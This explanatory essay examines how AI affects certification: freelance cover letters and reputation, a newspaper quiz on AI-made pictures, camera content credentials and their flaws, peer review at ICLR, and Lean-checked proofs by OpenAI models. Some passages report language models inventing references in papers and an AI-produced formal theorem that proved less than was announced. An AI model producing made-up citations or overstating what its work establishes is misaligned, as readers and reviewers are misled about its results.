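AI can also help people do the job. If weaker workers improve most, it matters less whom an employer hires, and a certificate that identifies the best workers loses value. The earlier calculation of the certificate premium excludes this effect because it fixed the value of a good item at 1 and a bad one at 0.

Suppose half of all workers build websites worth $200 and the other half build websites worth $100. At first, four out of five well-tailored letters come from the better half. The certifier makes no mistakes.

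| Situation | Value of a worker with a good letter | Value of a certified worker | Certificate premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters are informative | $180 | $200 | $20 |
| AI makes everyone's letter good | $150 | $200 | $50 |
| AI also raises weak workers' websites to $160 | $180 | $200 | $20 |

In this example, the second effect of AI exactly cancels the first. Which effect is stronger in a real market depends on how much AI narrows the gap in the work itself.

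Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, looked for the second effect on Upwork, another large freelance marketplace. Their data cover 49,610 workers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They used four parts of each worker's profile (self-description, education and experience, reputation, and hourly rate) to predict how many contracts the worker would win in each quarter. They measured each part's contribution as the average change in the prediction from adding it to every combination of the other parts. Then they compared how these contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in job categories more and less exposed to AI.

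In the most exposed categories, such as translation, the combined contribution of the three kinds of signal fell by about 7.8 per cent relative to unexposed work, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1 per cent. The contribution of reputation, which includes ratings, written feedback and badges such as "Top Rated", fell by 2.9 per cent, about as much as that of self-description. In the last year of the data, the combined fall reached 10.1 per cent.

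Because the contributions add up to predicted demand, their total had to fall when the number of contracts in the most exposed categories fell by 7 per cent. The study's new information is how that fall was divided, but the reputation figure is hard to interpret. That part of the profile includes the titles of past contracts, which reveal what kind of work someone does. If clients order fewer translations, the method may attribute the drop to text that identifies translators, even if the remaining clients care about ratings as much as ever. When Siddiq and Zhang randomly shuffled the exposure scores among job categories, 5.6 per cent of the shuffles produced changes in the reputation figure at least as large.

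A second test measures more directly whether workers had become interchangeable. The gap in demand between workers with strong and weak signals narrowed by 6 per cent more in the most exposed categories than in unexposed ones. In the last year of data, this difference was 10 per cent, and demand also shifted towards cheaper workers by 8 per cent. Random shuffles often matched one of these last-year changes (17 per cent of the time for the gap and 12 per cent for price) but rarely both together (0.5 per cent). The evidence that AI is narrowing differences between workers is therefore suggestive and rests mostly on the two changes occurring together.

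Reputation thus came to matter more on Freelancer.com and apparently less on Upwork, but the findings need not conflict. Siddiq and Zhang compare job categories with one another, so they would miss any increase in clients' reliance on ratings that was common to all categories. The Freelancer.com studies also cover work that is less exposed to AI. On Siddiq and Zhang's exposure scale, translation scores 0.80, web development 0.31 and search marketing 0.02. However, the scale's score of only 0.05 for software development looks dated, given what coding agents can do in 2026.

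Timing may also matter, because the Freelancer.com data end in July 2024, while the effects on Upwork were largest in the year to March 2026. In Galdin and Silbert's data from 2024, the time hired workers spent on their bids still predicted whether they would finish the job with a five-star rating almost as well as it had before ChatGPT. Real differences between coders remained, even though their letters no longer showed them. Nobody has yet repeated that test with the coding tools of 2026.

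### When AI makes applicants easier to tell apart

AI harms the screening of applicants if it improves weak applicants' pitches most, and helps if it improves strong applicants' pitches most. Bo Cowgill of Columbia Business School explained this condition in an interview with Benzell and Fradkin, *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, drawing on a paper of the same name that he wrote with two colleagues. Suppose a strong applicant's pitch scores 8 and a weak one's scores 4. If AI adds 1 point to the strong pitch and 4 to the weak one, the gap shrinks from 4 points to 1. If it adds 4 to the strong pitch and 1 to the weak one, the gap grows to 7.

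Cover letters on Freelancer.com fit the harmful case because the weakest writers gained most. According to Siddiq and Zhang, Cowgill and colleagues also found that AI can make screening less accurate by narrowing the gap between experts' and novices' letters. Cowgill's example of the helpful case is art, where a trained person can describe a picture to an image generator far better than a novice.

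Cowgill suspects that many tests fall into the harmful case because good applicants already score close to the maximum. A task that leaves them room to score higher, such as an open-ended analysis of a dataset, could let employers allow AI and still see who is best.

The helpful case may apply slightly even to cover letters. Cui and colleagues found that workers who had written better letters before the launch spent longer editing the AI's drafts. About three extra minutes of editing was associated with a 0.29-percentage-point rise in the chance of a job offer, from an average of 0.44 per cent. The editing may not have caused the rise, since workers may put more effort into applications for jobs that suit them.

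### Newcomers without a record

A shift from letters to reputation is hardest on people who have never been hired, because they lose a way to compete and need a first job to earn a score. Galdin and Silbert divided workers into 14 groups by region and time of application, and in every group newcomers had a higher average estimated ability than the workers with the best reputations. Some of that difference may reflect newcomers' extra time to write rather than their ability.

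None of these studies measures how much newcomers have lost. Cui and colleagues raise the concern without testing it, and Siddiq and Zhang include only workers who had won a contract in 2022. Newcomers, who have no record, made up 13 per cent of applications in Galdin and Silbert's sample before ChatGPT and 21 per cent afterwards, when records counted for more.

Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers could offer short trial contracts and judge people on the job. A separate certifier could also vouch for beginners. Siddiq and Zhang cite research by Christopher Stanton and Catherine Thomas on intermediaries that do this in online markets. Such an intermediary could help employers identify capable newcomers, as cover letters used to, if it tests their work rather than relying on what they write about themselves.

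## Trusted news, signed photographs and AI fakes

A newspaper acts partly as a certifier for its readers. Reporters and editors check claims before printing them, and readers who can't check a story themselves rely on the paper's name. Unlike an independent inspector, a newspaper also writes much of what it vouches for. But its subscribers pay part of the cost, which makes it closer to a certifier paid by buyers than to one paid by sellers. AI fakes could make the paper's name more valuable by making other sources less reliable, or they could lead readers to doubt everything, including the paper.

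### A quiz about AI pictures

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) tested both possibilities on readers of Süddeutsche Zeitung (SZ), a respected Munich newspaper with about 285,000 online subscribers. One of the four researchers works for SZ. In February and March 2025, SZ invited people to take a short quiz, emailing subscribers and showing a pop-up window to a small share of its website's visitors. Of the 17,199 people who took the quiz, 16,195 were subscribers.

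The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two versions of the quiz. The treatment group saw three pairs of news pictures and had to say whether AI had made the left one, the right one, both or neither. The control group saw similar pairs of real photographs and had to name the countries where they were taken. Only the treatment group therefore found out how hard it is to spot a fake. Its members got 28 per cent of the answers right, little better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and more than a third of them got every pair wrong. The control group got 88 per cent right.

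The AI quiz raised concern about disinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It also slightly lowered trust in every outlet and platform in the survey, from Germany's public broadcasters to TikTok. Trust in SZ fell by 0.02 points from an average of 2.91 on a scale with a maximum of 3. The amount readers said they would pay did not change detectably.

The researchers could match about 6,000 participants to records of what they read and whether they stayed subscribed. These readers averaged 4.7 visits a day to SZ's pages. In the three days after the quiz, the treatment group's visits rose by 2.5 per cent relative to the control group's. The effect faded and was indistinguishable from zero by the third week. After five months, the share of readers who still subscribed was 1.1 percentage points higher in the treatment group, which means that about a third fewer had cancelled. Campante and colleagues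 value this improvement in retention at €456,000 a year.

Cancellations were rare in both groups, so this difference comes to fewer than 40 people in a treatment group of about 3,000. With numbers this small, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.1 points. It is also unclear why a four-minute quiz would still affect cancellations months after the extra visits had stopped.

The AI quiz was much harder than the other one, and any hard quiz might draw people back to a website. Campante and colleagues checked this within the control group, where readers who found the questions hard behaved no differently from those who found them easy. In the treatment group, the extra visits came mainly from people who had found the AI pictures hard to judge. That fits the idea that readers were reacting to their own inability to spot fakes, though people who struggle with such a quiz may also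 differ from others in other ways.

### How a paper can lose trust and gain readers

Campante and colleagues use a simple model to explain how lower trust can accompany more reading. Readers want accurate information, and they use a source less if its reports tend to be further from the truth. AI fakes add the same amount of error to every source, but a trustworthy outlet can offset part of that error, for example by checking pictures before it prints them. Its reports still become less accurate, but by less than its rivals' reports do.

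An example with made-up numbers shows how much the paper has to offset. Suppose a reader combines reports from a newspaper and a rival source that make independent errors. The best estimate weights each source in inverse proportion to its variance, which measures how widely its reports scatter around the truth. A source with half the variance therefore gets twice the weight.

| Situation | Newspaper's variance | Rival's variance | Weight on the newspaper |
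|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI fakes | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Fakes add 2 to both sources | 3 | 4 | 57% |
| The newspaper offsets three quarters of the damage | 1.5 | 4 | 73% |

If the newspaper does nothing, it loses weight relative to its rival, because the same extra error is proportionally worse for a more accurate source. It has to offset half of the extra error to keep its original weight. A newspaper that started with a quarter of its rival's variance would have to offset three quarters. To benefit from a flood of fakes, a paper therefore has to be much better than its rivals at keeping fakes out, as well as having a good reputation.

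In an extended version of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on this. Better outlets spend more, and they can charge higher prices as misinformation grows. The experiment did not support the price prediction, since readers' stated willingness to pay stayed the same, but one short quiz is a weak test.

The quiz changed what readers believed about fakes but did not change how many fakes they met or how well SZ dealt with them. Nobody measured SZ's false pass rate, the share of fake pictures that get past its editors. If SZ printed several convincing fakes during a real flood, its readers might react differently.

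### Loyal readers and light readers

Because 94 per cent of participants already subscribed, the experiment mostly shows whether a trusted outlet can keep its customers and provides little evidence on whether fakes would bring in new ones. People who have never paid for SZ may trust another source or none.

The response came from the paper's heaviest readers, who averaged more than 11 visits a day. Light readers became just as concerned about disinformation, but their visits showed no detectable change. Campante (2025), in *AI Misinformation and Trust in News*, registered this comparison before the experiment began, so it was not picked to fit the results. Still, light readers visited only about once every three days, so a 2.5 per cent rise would have meant less than one extra visit per reader in a hundred days, which the experiment was too small to detect. Light readers may have responded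 in the same proportion as everyone else, but so few extra visits would be worth little to the paper.

A February 2026 survey of a different sample of 1,683 people found no significant effect on concern or trust. The survey was large enough to detect a rise in concern as big as the original one, so the effect had disappeared by then.

The same team ran a larger trial in September 2025. According to its registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), it covered about 150,000 subscribers in three equal groups. One group received an email linking to an article with a quiz on spotting AI-generated videos, another received a link to an ordinary SZ article, and the third received nothing. Comparing the groups should separate any effect of the warning about AI from any effect of being reminded of the paper. The registry lists the trial as completed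 but contains no results.

### How a camera signs a photograph

If SZ's readers could barely do better than guessing, a newspaper's picture editor can't rely on looking closely either. With provenance certificates, the camera attaches a record to the picture when taking it, and later viewers check that record instead of judging the picture by eye.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), backed by Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon among others, publishes the main open standard for such records, which it calls Content Credentials. When a photographer takes a picture, the camera computes a hash of the image, a short string of characters that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the data it covers. The camera stores the hash in a file called a manifest, along with statements about which device took the picture and when. Editing software can later add what it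 changed, and an AI image generator can record that it made the image.

The camera then signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that nobody has changed the manifest since. A checking tool can also recompute the hash from the picture and compare it with the one in the manifest. If they differ, someone has altered the picture.

A public key does not show whose it is, so the manifest comes with a digital certificate, a file in which an issuing authority states that the key belongs to, say, a Nikon camera. Another authority may vouch for that one, and the chain continues until it reaches an authority that the verification tool already trusts. If a thief steals a key or a camera turns out to be faulty, the issuer can revoke the certificate. Revocation doesn't change pictures already in circulation, so it works only if the tool checks whether the certificate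 is still valid.

Even a perfect chain shows only who signed the record and that the signed data are unchanged, not that the picture is true. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft, a co-founder of C2PA, points out that how much viewers should believe the content depends on how much they trust the signer.

A missing record proves even less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that credentials are optional and that screenshots and most uploads strip them out. So many honest photographs lack credentials that their absence is not a reliable bad sign, unlike a missing inspection report in the earlier used-car example. Young and colleagues worry that people will dismiss genuine pictures because they lack credentials.

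They also warn of attacks that make real pictures look synthetic and synthetic ones look real. They judge that an ordinary offline camera can't support high-confidence results. It would need a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware where the person holding the camera can't interfere with the signing process.

### Nikon's revoked certificates

Nikon (2025) added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025, in an update that it said would make images more credible. Just over a week later, it confirmed a fault found by a photographer, Adam Horshack, in which one of the camera's shooting modes could lead it to sign a picture it had not taken. Horshack first got it to sign a photograph from a camera without the feature and then, within weeks, an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane.

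Nikon suspended the service and told customers it would invalidate every digital certificate it had issued for the feature, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Nikon said the credentials on existing pictures no longer counted as evidence of origin, so even honest photographers lost their proof. Cameras that already held a certificate could keep signing pictures until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service.

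The pug image also continued to pass, because the software for checking credentials didn't look for revoked digital certificates by default. When Horshack turned that check on, the image failed, as it should have. Horshack thought Nikon had done all it could and asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the check automatic.

The problem remained months later. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues checked an image signed in this way with two tools. Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid and the other reported it as invalid, but neither showed that Nikon had revoked the digital certificate, a step the paper dates to November 2025. Nikon's service was still switched off in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

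The false certificates came to light because an outsider looked for a fault and published the result, using an image that nobody could mistake for news. If someone had quietly signed a plausible picture of a bombing, the credentials would have given viewers no reason to suspect it. The probability of detecting such a picture might have been close to zero before Horshack's discovery, and afterwards it still depended on which tool a viewer used and how they had set it up.

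### Who checks the checking tools

Golaszewski and colleagues, mostly from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, trace the failure to the standard. C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy, because asking an issuer about a digital certificate can reveal what someone is looking at. The researchers reply that tools could download a list of all revoked certificates, which would reveal less, but the standard forbids this.

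They also found that someone could replace the date on a signed picture without the tools detecting it. On Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, the signature did not cover the location data, so they could change a photograph's recorded location and a checking tool would display the false one. Credentials can also expire. An image from a trial run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

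C2PA's conformance programme certifies cameras and checking tools. But according to Golaszewski and colleagues, the programme relies largely on what companies report about their own products and does not examine how the products work or their source code. They want independent security audits and advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence yet.

Young and colleagues are more optimistic about the programme. Since version 2.3 of the standard, released in January 2026, the programme has defined security levels for signing, so checking tools can tell well-protected devices from poorly protected ones. Young and colleagues recommend showing the public only high-confidence results. Golaszewski and colleagues agree that version 2.3 adopted some of their own suggestions, but say that version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. Security levels would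 help with cameras like Nikon's only if someone tests whether each device meets the requirements of its level and the tools stop accepting devices that fail.

### Signed pictures in use

Adoption has continued despite these problems. Canon (2026) announced in May that it would roll out a system for news organisations, starting in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The system issues digital certificates, adds trusted timestamps and checks a picture's history, but works with only two camera models. TikTok announced in July that it was joining C2PA's steering committee, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

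By December 2026, Sony was offering separate services for individual photographers and news organisations. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* covers still images but not video. It can test whether the camera was pointing at a three-dimensional subject, which guards against photos of a fake on a screen. Brecher reports in *Sony-Kameras können jetzt Echtheit von Fotos verifizieren* that Sony sells proof of authenticity through two paid subscriptions for selected cameras.

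Photographers who subscribe are therefore in a seller-pays arrangement, but the usual danger of capture, that the seller buys a favourable verdict, does not arise. The camera signs automatically, without any assessment of the picture. The danger is instead that the maker will be tempted to play down flaws in its own product. Nikon did not do this and accepted a long suspension, though it could hardly have stayed silent after Horshack had published the flaw. Sony also co-chairs C2PA's steering committee, so it helps to write the standard for the certificates it sells.

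The value of these credentials depends on how viewers interpret the label. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of the research, warns that a label can draw attention to a picture's source while leading people to mistake a credible record for proof that the picture is true. A viewer who makes this mistake would be easier to fool with a staged photograph than one who saw no label. How viewers interpret the label depends on its wording and position, and on how the display treats pictures without credentials.

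The review proposes a more realistic test than checking whether a signature survives copying. Researchers would follow one picture from its creation to a dispute about it and keep an accurate record of every change. They would give each reviewer only the evidence they would normally have, then measure whether the reviewers made better decisions. This would come much closer to measuring a certificate's worth than counting signed pictures.

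### Human-authorship marks for books

Some readers want to know that a person wrote a book, however good the book is. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) describes human authorship as a credence quality.

Origin labels can affect what people will pay for art. McGurk and Khachaturov cite experiments in which people valued identical works more highly when the label named a human creator. In an auction study by Graelin Mandel and Alex Imas, people paid less for artwork they believed AI had helped make, and even slight AI involvement lowered its value sharply. These studies measure the value of a claim that buyers believe, but don't show that a mark on a book would earn a lasting premium once readers knew how easily an author could claim it falsely. McGurk and Khachaturov find only early signs of a separate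 market for human work, such as Cara, an artists' portfolio site that bans AI-generated images.

Such marks can involve very little checking. In 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' association, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books. Authors declare that they wrote the text themselves, apart from minor help such as spell-checking, and sign a licence to use the mark. The Guild can act against someone who breaks the licence, but only if it learns that the declaration was false.

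More thorough checking is difficult. Experts dispute the use of software for detecting AI text because it is still unreliable. Young and colleagues note that C2PA records work for text only inside certain file types, such as PDFs, and that paraphrasing can remove a hidden watermark from text. Even a complete record of an author's keystrokes would not prove that the author composed the text, since they could be copying from a chatbot on another screen.

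McGurk and Khachaturov propose certifying people's roles in the work instead, such as who wrote it, who reviewed it and which stages used AI. They want the least evidence that will support each claim, because constant monitoring of writers would turn verification into surveillance. Requiring less evidence protects authors' privacy but makes lying easier. If slight AI involvement lowers a book's value as much as it seems to lower a picture's, an author who used a chatbot for a single chapter has a strong reason to deny it.

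## Peer review under a flood of papers, and proofs a computer can check

Scientific journals and conferences certify research through peer review. An editor sends each paper to a few other researchers, who read it, write reports and recommend accepting or rejecting it. Authors neither choose nor pay the reviewers, so they can't easily buy a favourable report. But most reviewers are volunteers with research of their own to do, so a rush of papers mostly means that each one gets less attention. In a paid market, a rush of customers would push up fees and draw in more inspectors.

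In mathematics, by contrast, software can now check the logic of a proof line by line. People still want certifiers, but for different things.

### More papers than careful readers

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main places where AI researchers publish, received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting, up from about 11,600 a year earlier. About 18,000 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four per submission. If a careful review takes four hours, that is about 170 years of full-time work. A fee could deter people from submitting weak papers, as it could deter sellers of bad items, but submitting is free.

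AI probably explains part of the growth. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Scientists who began drafting with language models then produced 23.7 to 89.3 per cent more papers, depending on their field and background, though they may have been about to publish more anyway. More papers need not mean worse science, since some researchers have good results but lack the time or the English to write them up.

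The study, first published in *Science* in December 2025, also found that AI had reversed the relationship between complex writing and quality. Complex prose used to go with better papers, but AI brought in many manuscripts with complex language and weak content. The cover letters on Freelancer.com only stopped being informative, whereas an editor who used complex prose to decide which AI-assisted papers deserved a full review would tend to choose the weaker ones. Editors therefore need reviewers to read more papers carefully, but reviewers have less time for each.

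### arXiv sends papers to another certifier

arXiv is a free online archive where researchers post preprints. Volunteer moderators screen submissions but don't review them in depth. On 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that it would take review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. HKUST Library quotes arXiv's explanation that language models had made papers without new results fast and easy to write. Many of the review articles were little more than annotated bibliographies, arXiv complained, according to 404 Media.

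The rule makes a journal's approval more valuable, because an author now needs it to reach arXiv's readers as well as the journal's. The rule saves arXiv's moderators work but gives journal reviewers more. It also allows rating shopping, in which sellers seek several assessments and publish only the favourable one. Suppose each journal wrongly accepts 5 per cent of bad surveys and makes its errors independently. An author who is willing to try ten journals has a 40 per cent chance of getting a bad survey accepted, and arXiv's moderators see only the acceptance.

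arXiv may extend the rule to other fields if similar waves of AI-written submissions reach them, according to The Decoder. That would move still more of the checking to journals and conferences, where AI had already begun to affect the reviews themselves.

### AI on the reviewers' side

Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, grew suspicious of reviews of his ICLR papers because they were unusually wordy and asked for odd statistical analyses. He offered a reward to anyone who would scan the conference for AI text. Pangram Labs, which sells detection software, then screened 75,800 reviews. It classed 21 per cent as entirely AI-written and found some sign of AI use in more than half, according to Slashdot's summary of a report in *Nature*.

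If those reviews had been distributed among papers at random, about 61 per cent of papers with four reviews would have received at least one. An AI-written review may still be right about a paper, but the reviewer who submitted it may not have read the paper.

The problem became known because ICLR publishes its reviews, so an outsider could examine all of them at once. Many journals keep reviews confidential, so an author who suspects that AI wrote one has little to compare it with.

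ICLR let reviewers use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the review. It ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs, the senior volunteers who oversee reviewers, when both classed a review as entirely AI-written. Requiring both to agree protects reviewers from false accusations but lets more AI reviews through. The chairs then judged whether the review was poor. Reviewers they repeatedly flag for poor work will lose their place in the pool.

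Midway through the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that handles the reviews, and published the names of many authors, reviewers and area chairs. ICLR soon received reports of threats, harassment and collusion, with reviewers under pressure to change their scores. This is capture by intimidation instead of payment, and anonymity had been the main protection against it. The organisers restored the scores to their values before authors replied to the reviews, then assigned new area chairs to every paper. Papers with a given score fared about as well as in earlier years, which suggests that the repair worked.

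### Invented references

Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist. ICLR used software to look up each submission's references in bibliographic databases and on the web. The software raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so an area chair and then the programme chairs checked every flagged reference. At least three people examined each suspect paper. The organisers rejected every paper with a reference confirmed to be made up, without waiting for reviewers' verdicts, and let authors appeal. They didn't say how many papers had made-up references, but said these papers helped explain why an unusually high number, 779 in all, were rejected without waiting for reviewers' verdicts.

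GPTZero, another seller of detection software, scanned more than 4,800 papers that the NeurIPS conference accepted in 2025 and reported about 100 invented references in roughly 50 of them. That is only about 1 per cent of the papers, but reviewers could have caught these errors with a web search.

An invented reference is an easily detected warning sign that the authors didn't check their own work. It will stop being useful once authors run the same software before submitting, since they can remove the false references without improving the science. Kusumegi and colleagues examined only citations that they could confirm as real, so their figures don't cover invented ones. Their co-author Mathijs de Vaan is studying those separately, according to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026).

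### How often reviewers are wrong

Measuring the false pass rate of peer review would require knowing which papers are bad. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS measured agreement between reviewers, which is easier, by giving 882 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 23 per cent of the papers, and each rejected about half of those that the other accepted. Such frequent disagreement means that acceptance depends a lot on luck, though even agreement would not prove the committees right, since both can make the same mistake.

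Mathematical papers allow a better test, because experts can usually settle whether a step is wrong. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI system that looks for mistakes in proofs. Its makers ran it on 11 preprints in which OpenAI reported AI solutions to central problems. In each one, it found a significant mistake that OpenAI's internal models had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), but the main conclusions survived correction. A sample of 11 papers chosen by OSVerify's makers can't give a general error rate, and the result doesn't show how often the system raises false alarms.

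Another of its cases shows how little repeated AI review can add. A mathematician used GPT-6 Pro, an OpenAI model, to draft a proof and Codex, the company's coding agent, to review it. OSVerify found a major error, which GPT-6 Pro repaired. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then identified a second error that broke the proof. The three clean reviews came from one company's products, so they were poor checks on each other.

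### What a proof checker establishes

In all these examples, a person or a model reads a paper and may overlook something. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, leaves much less for the reader to check. A mathematician or an AI writes the theorem as a precise statement in code, then writes the proof as a series of steps. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and results it has already checked. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust the author, or even understand the proof.

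This makes a proof checker very resistant to a flood. With one good item in a hundred and a false pass rate of 5 per cent, only 17 per cent of certified items were good. With the same share of good items, if a checker wrongly passed one bad proof in a million, 99.99 per cent of certified proofs would be good. Lean's developers did have to repair a flaw in its kernel in 2026. But experts can look for a single fault of that kind, whereas each human review can go wrong in a different way.

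Translating proofs into Lean also exposes errors that human readers left uncorrected. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to translate a published proof in quantum complexity theory into 126,367 lines of Lean, and had to correct some of the proof's conditions and intermediate error bounds. The work took 63 days, whereas specialist teams have needed years for comparable projects.

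A valid proof can still prove the wrong statement, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. If someone writes this in Lean for "natural numbers", the statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it would compile, so the author would notice. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove than intended are more dangerous, because a proof of the easier statement does compile.

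An expert can read a short statement in minutes, but some statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom used AI to write a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what Axiom's version of the theorem means. In November, the mathematician who wrote the Xena post had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions.

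The largest test so far began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released several hundred mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Xena counts 722 papers, nearly half of them with some Lean code. OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs "could have issues" (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026), and it has since withdrawn three of those results because of a sign error. But for about 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, while its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who assumed so would have been wrong for about one in eight of these results.

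Even running the check can be hard. Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it. He declined to vouch for it until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Yang–Mills theory and a theorem that was too weak

Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and physicists have used it successfully for decades. But nobody had proved that the full quantum version makes mathematical sense without approximations. That proof is the first half of one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. In late October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had proved it.

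Before publishing the proof, OpenAI took it to David Gross, a Nobel laureate who made a major discovery about the theory. *Yang-Mills Exists*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons (2026), interprets this as an attempt to win the approval of a pillar of the field. Researchers had long disagreed about what would count as a solution, so a proof needed people's endorsement as well as a computer check. Gross recruited four other physicists and mathematicians, including Arthur Jaffe, a leading figure in this kind of work. OpenAI thus chose its own certifier, as sellers do under seller-pays, although it picked someone with a large reputation to lose.

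In early November the committee was comparing the definitions and statements in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, rather than rechecking the logic, according to Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. By 25 November, Douglas and colleagues had reported that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the proof rests.

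The announced result was true, but the theorem OpenAI first put forward did not establish it, and no computer check could have revealed the difference. The committee's certificate was valuable because its members knew what needed to be proved.

The committee had kept the proof private while checking it, which annoyed many researchers. It came to think that a short delay is useful, because readers then receive a proof with an account of what it establishes. But it also decided that the people who apply a rule on delays shouldn't set it. It released all the remaining material on 25 November, marked as unassessed, and said that releasing it was not an endorsement.

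Publishing at once has its own weakness, because errors can go unnoticed if nobody checks the work. In September, OpenAI put online the Lean code for an earlier result, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. Anyone could have audited it, but as of 20 September *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) had found no announcement that an outsider had compiled the code and confirmed that its statements matched the prize problem.

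### A result people believed without reading the proof

The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture went more smoothly. The conjecture concerns polyhedra, which are flat-faced shapes such as cubes, in any number of dimensions. Businesses use linear programming for problems such as finding the cheapest production plan. The possible plans form a polyhedron, and the simplex method, a standard way to find the best plan, moves along its edges from corner to corner.

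Warren Hirsch asked whether *n* − *d* edges are always enough to get from any corner to any other, where *n* is the number of faces and *d* the number of dimensions. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. Francisco Santos found an exception in 2010. Researchers then asked the weaker question of whether the distance always stays below some polynomial in *n* and *d*, such as *n*²*d*. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls leading an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried to settle this question. OpenAI's AI proved on 24 November 2026 that no such polynomial exists.

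Huiberts had not looked at the proof but wrote in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, "I see they have a Lean certificate so I believe the claim." A specialist thus accepted within days a result that referees might have taken months to check. The conjecture takes only a few lines to state, so there is much less room for a mismatch between it and its Lean statement than there is with Yang–Mills theory.

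Huiberts then explained why the result matters, which the Lean certificate could not do. No version of the simplex method that visits only exact corners can be guaranteed to run in polynomial time. But the smallest exception that OpenAI's proof constructs has about 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions. Real programs also don't follow the edges exactly. Many shift the faces slightly, and Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that a version of the method that does this runs in polynomial time. The disproof therefore changes theory more than practice, and a manager who runs such software can ignore it.

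### What people still certify

A proof checker also can't establish who deserves credit. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on Navier–Stokes with AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex, when OpenAI announced its own proof. Buckmaster asked OpenAI employees whether the model had been trained on the pair's Codex sessions. He was told that the model did not look up user data, but he got no answer about training, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. Buckmaster accused nobody, and OpenAI maintains that its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work in advance. Settling the matter would require a reliable certificate of the proof's provenance, which an outsider could issue only with access to OpenAI's records.

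Some mathematicians object to the volume itself. The Association for Human Mathematics called the October release a demonstration of power rather than scholarship and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. Even mathematicians who welcome the results need someone to tell them which of the 722 papers to read.

Automated proof checking can therefore increase the total demand for human judgment. Suppose a referee used to spend 80 hours checking a paper's logic and 20 hours judging whether the theorem answers the original question, who deserves credit and why the result matters. If a computer checks the logic instead, each paper takes the referee 20 hours. But if AI also increases the number of papers tenfold, the total work doubles. Demand for referees falls only if the number of papers grows less than fivefold.

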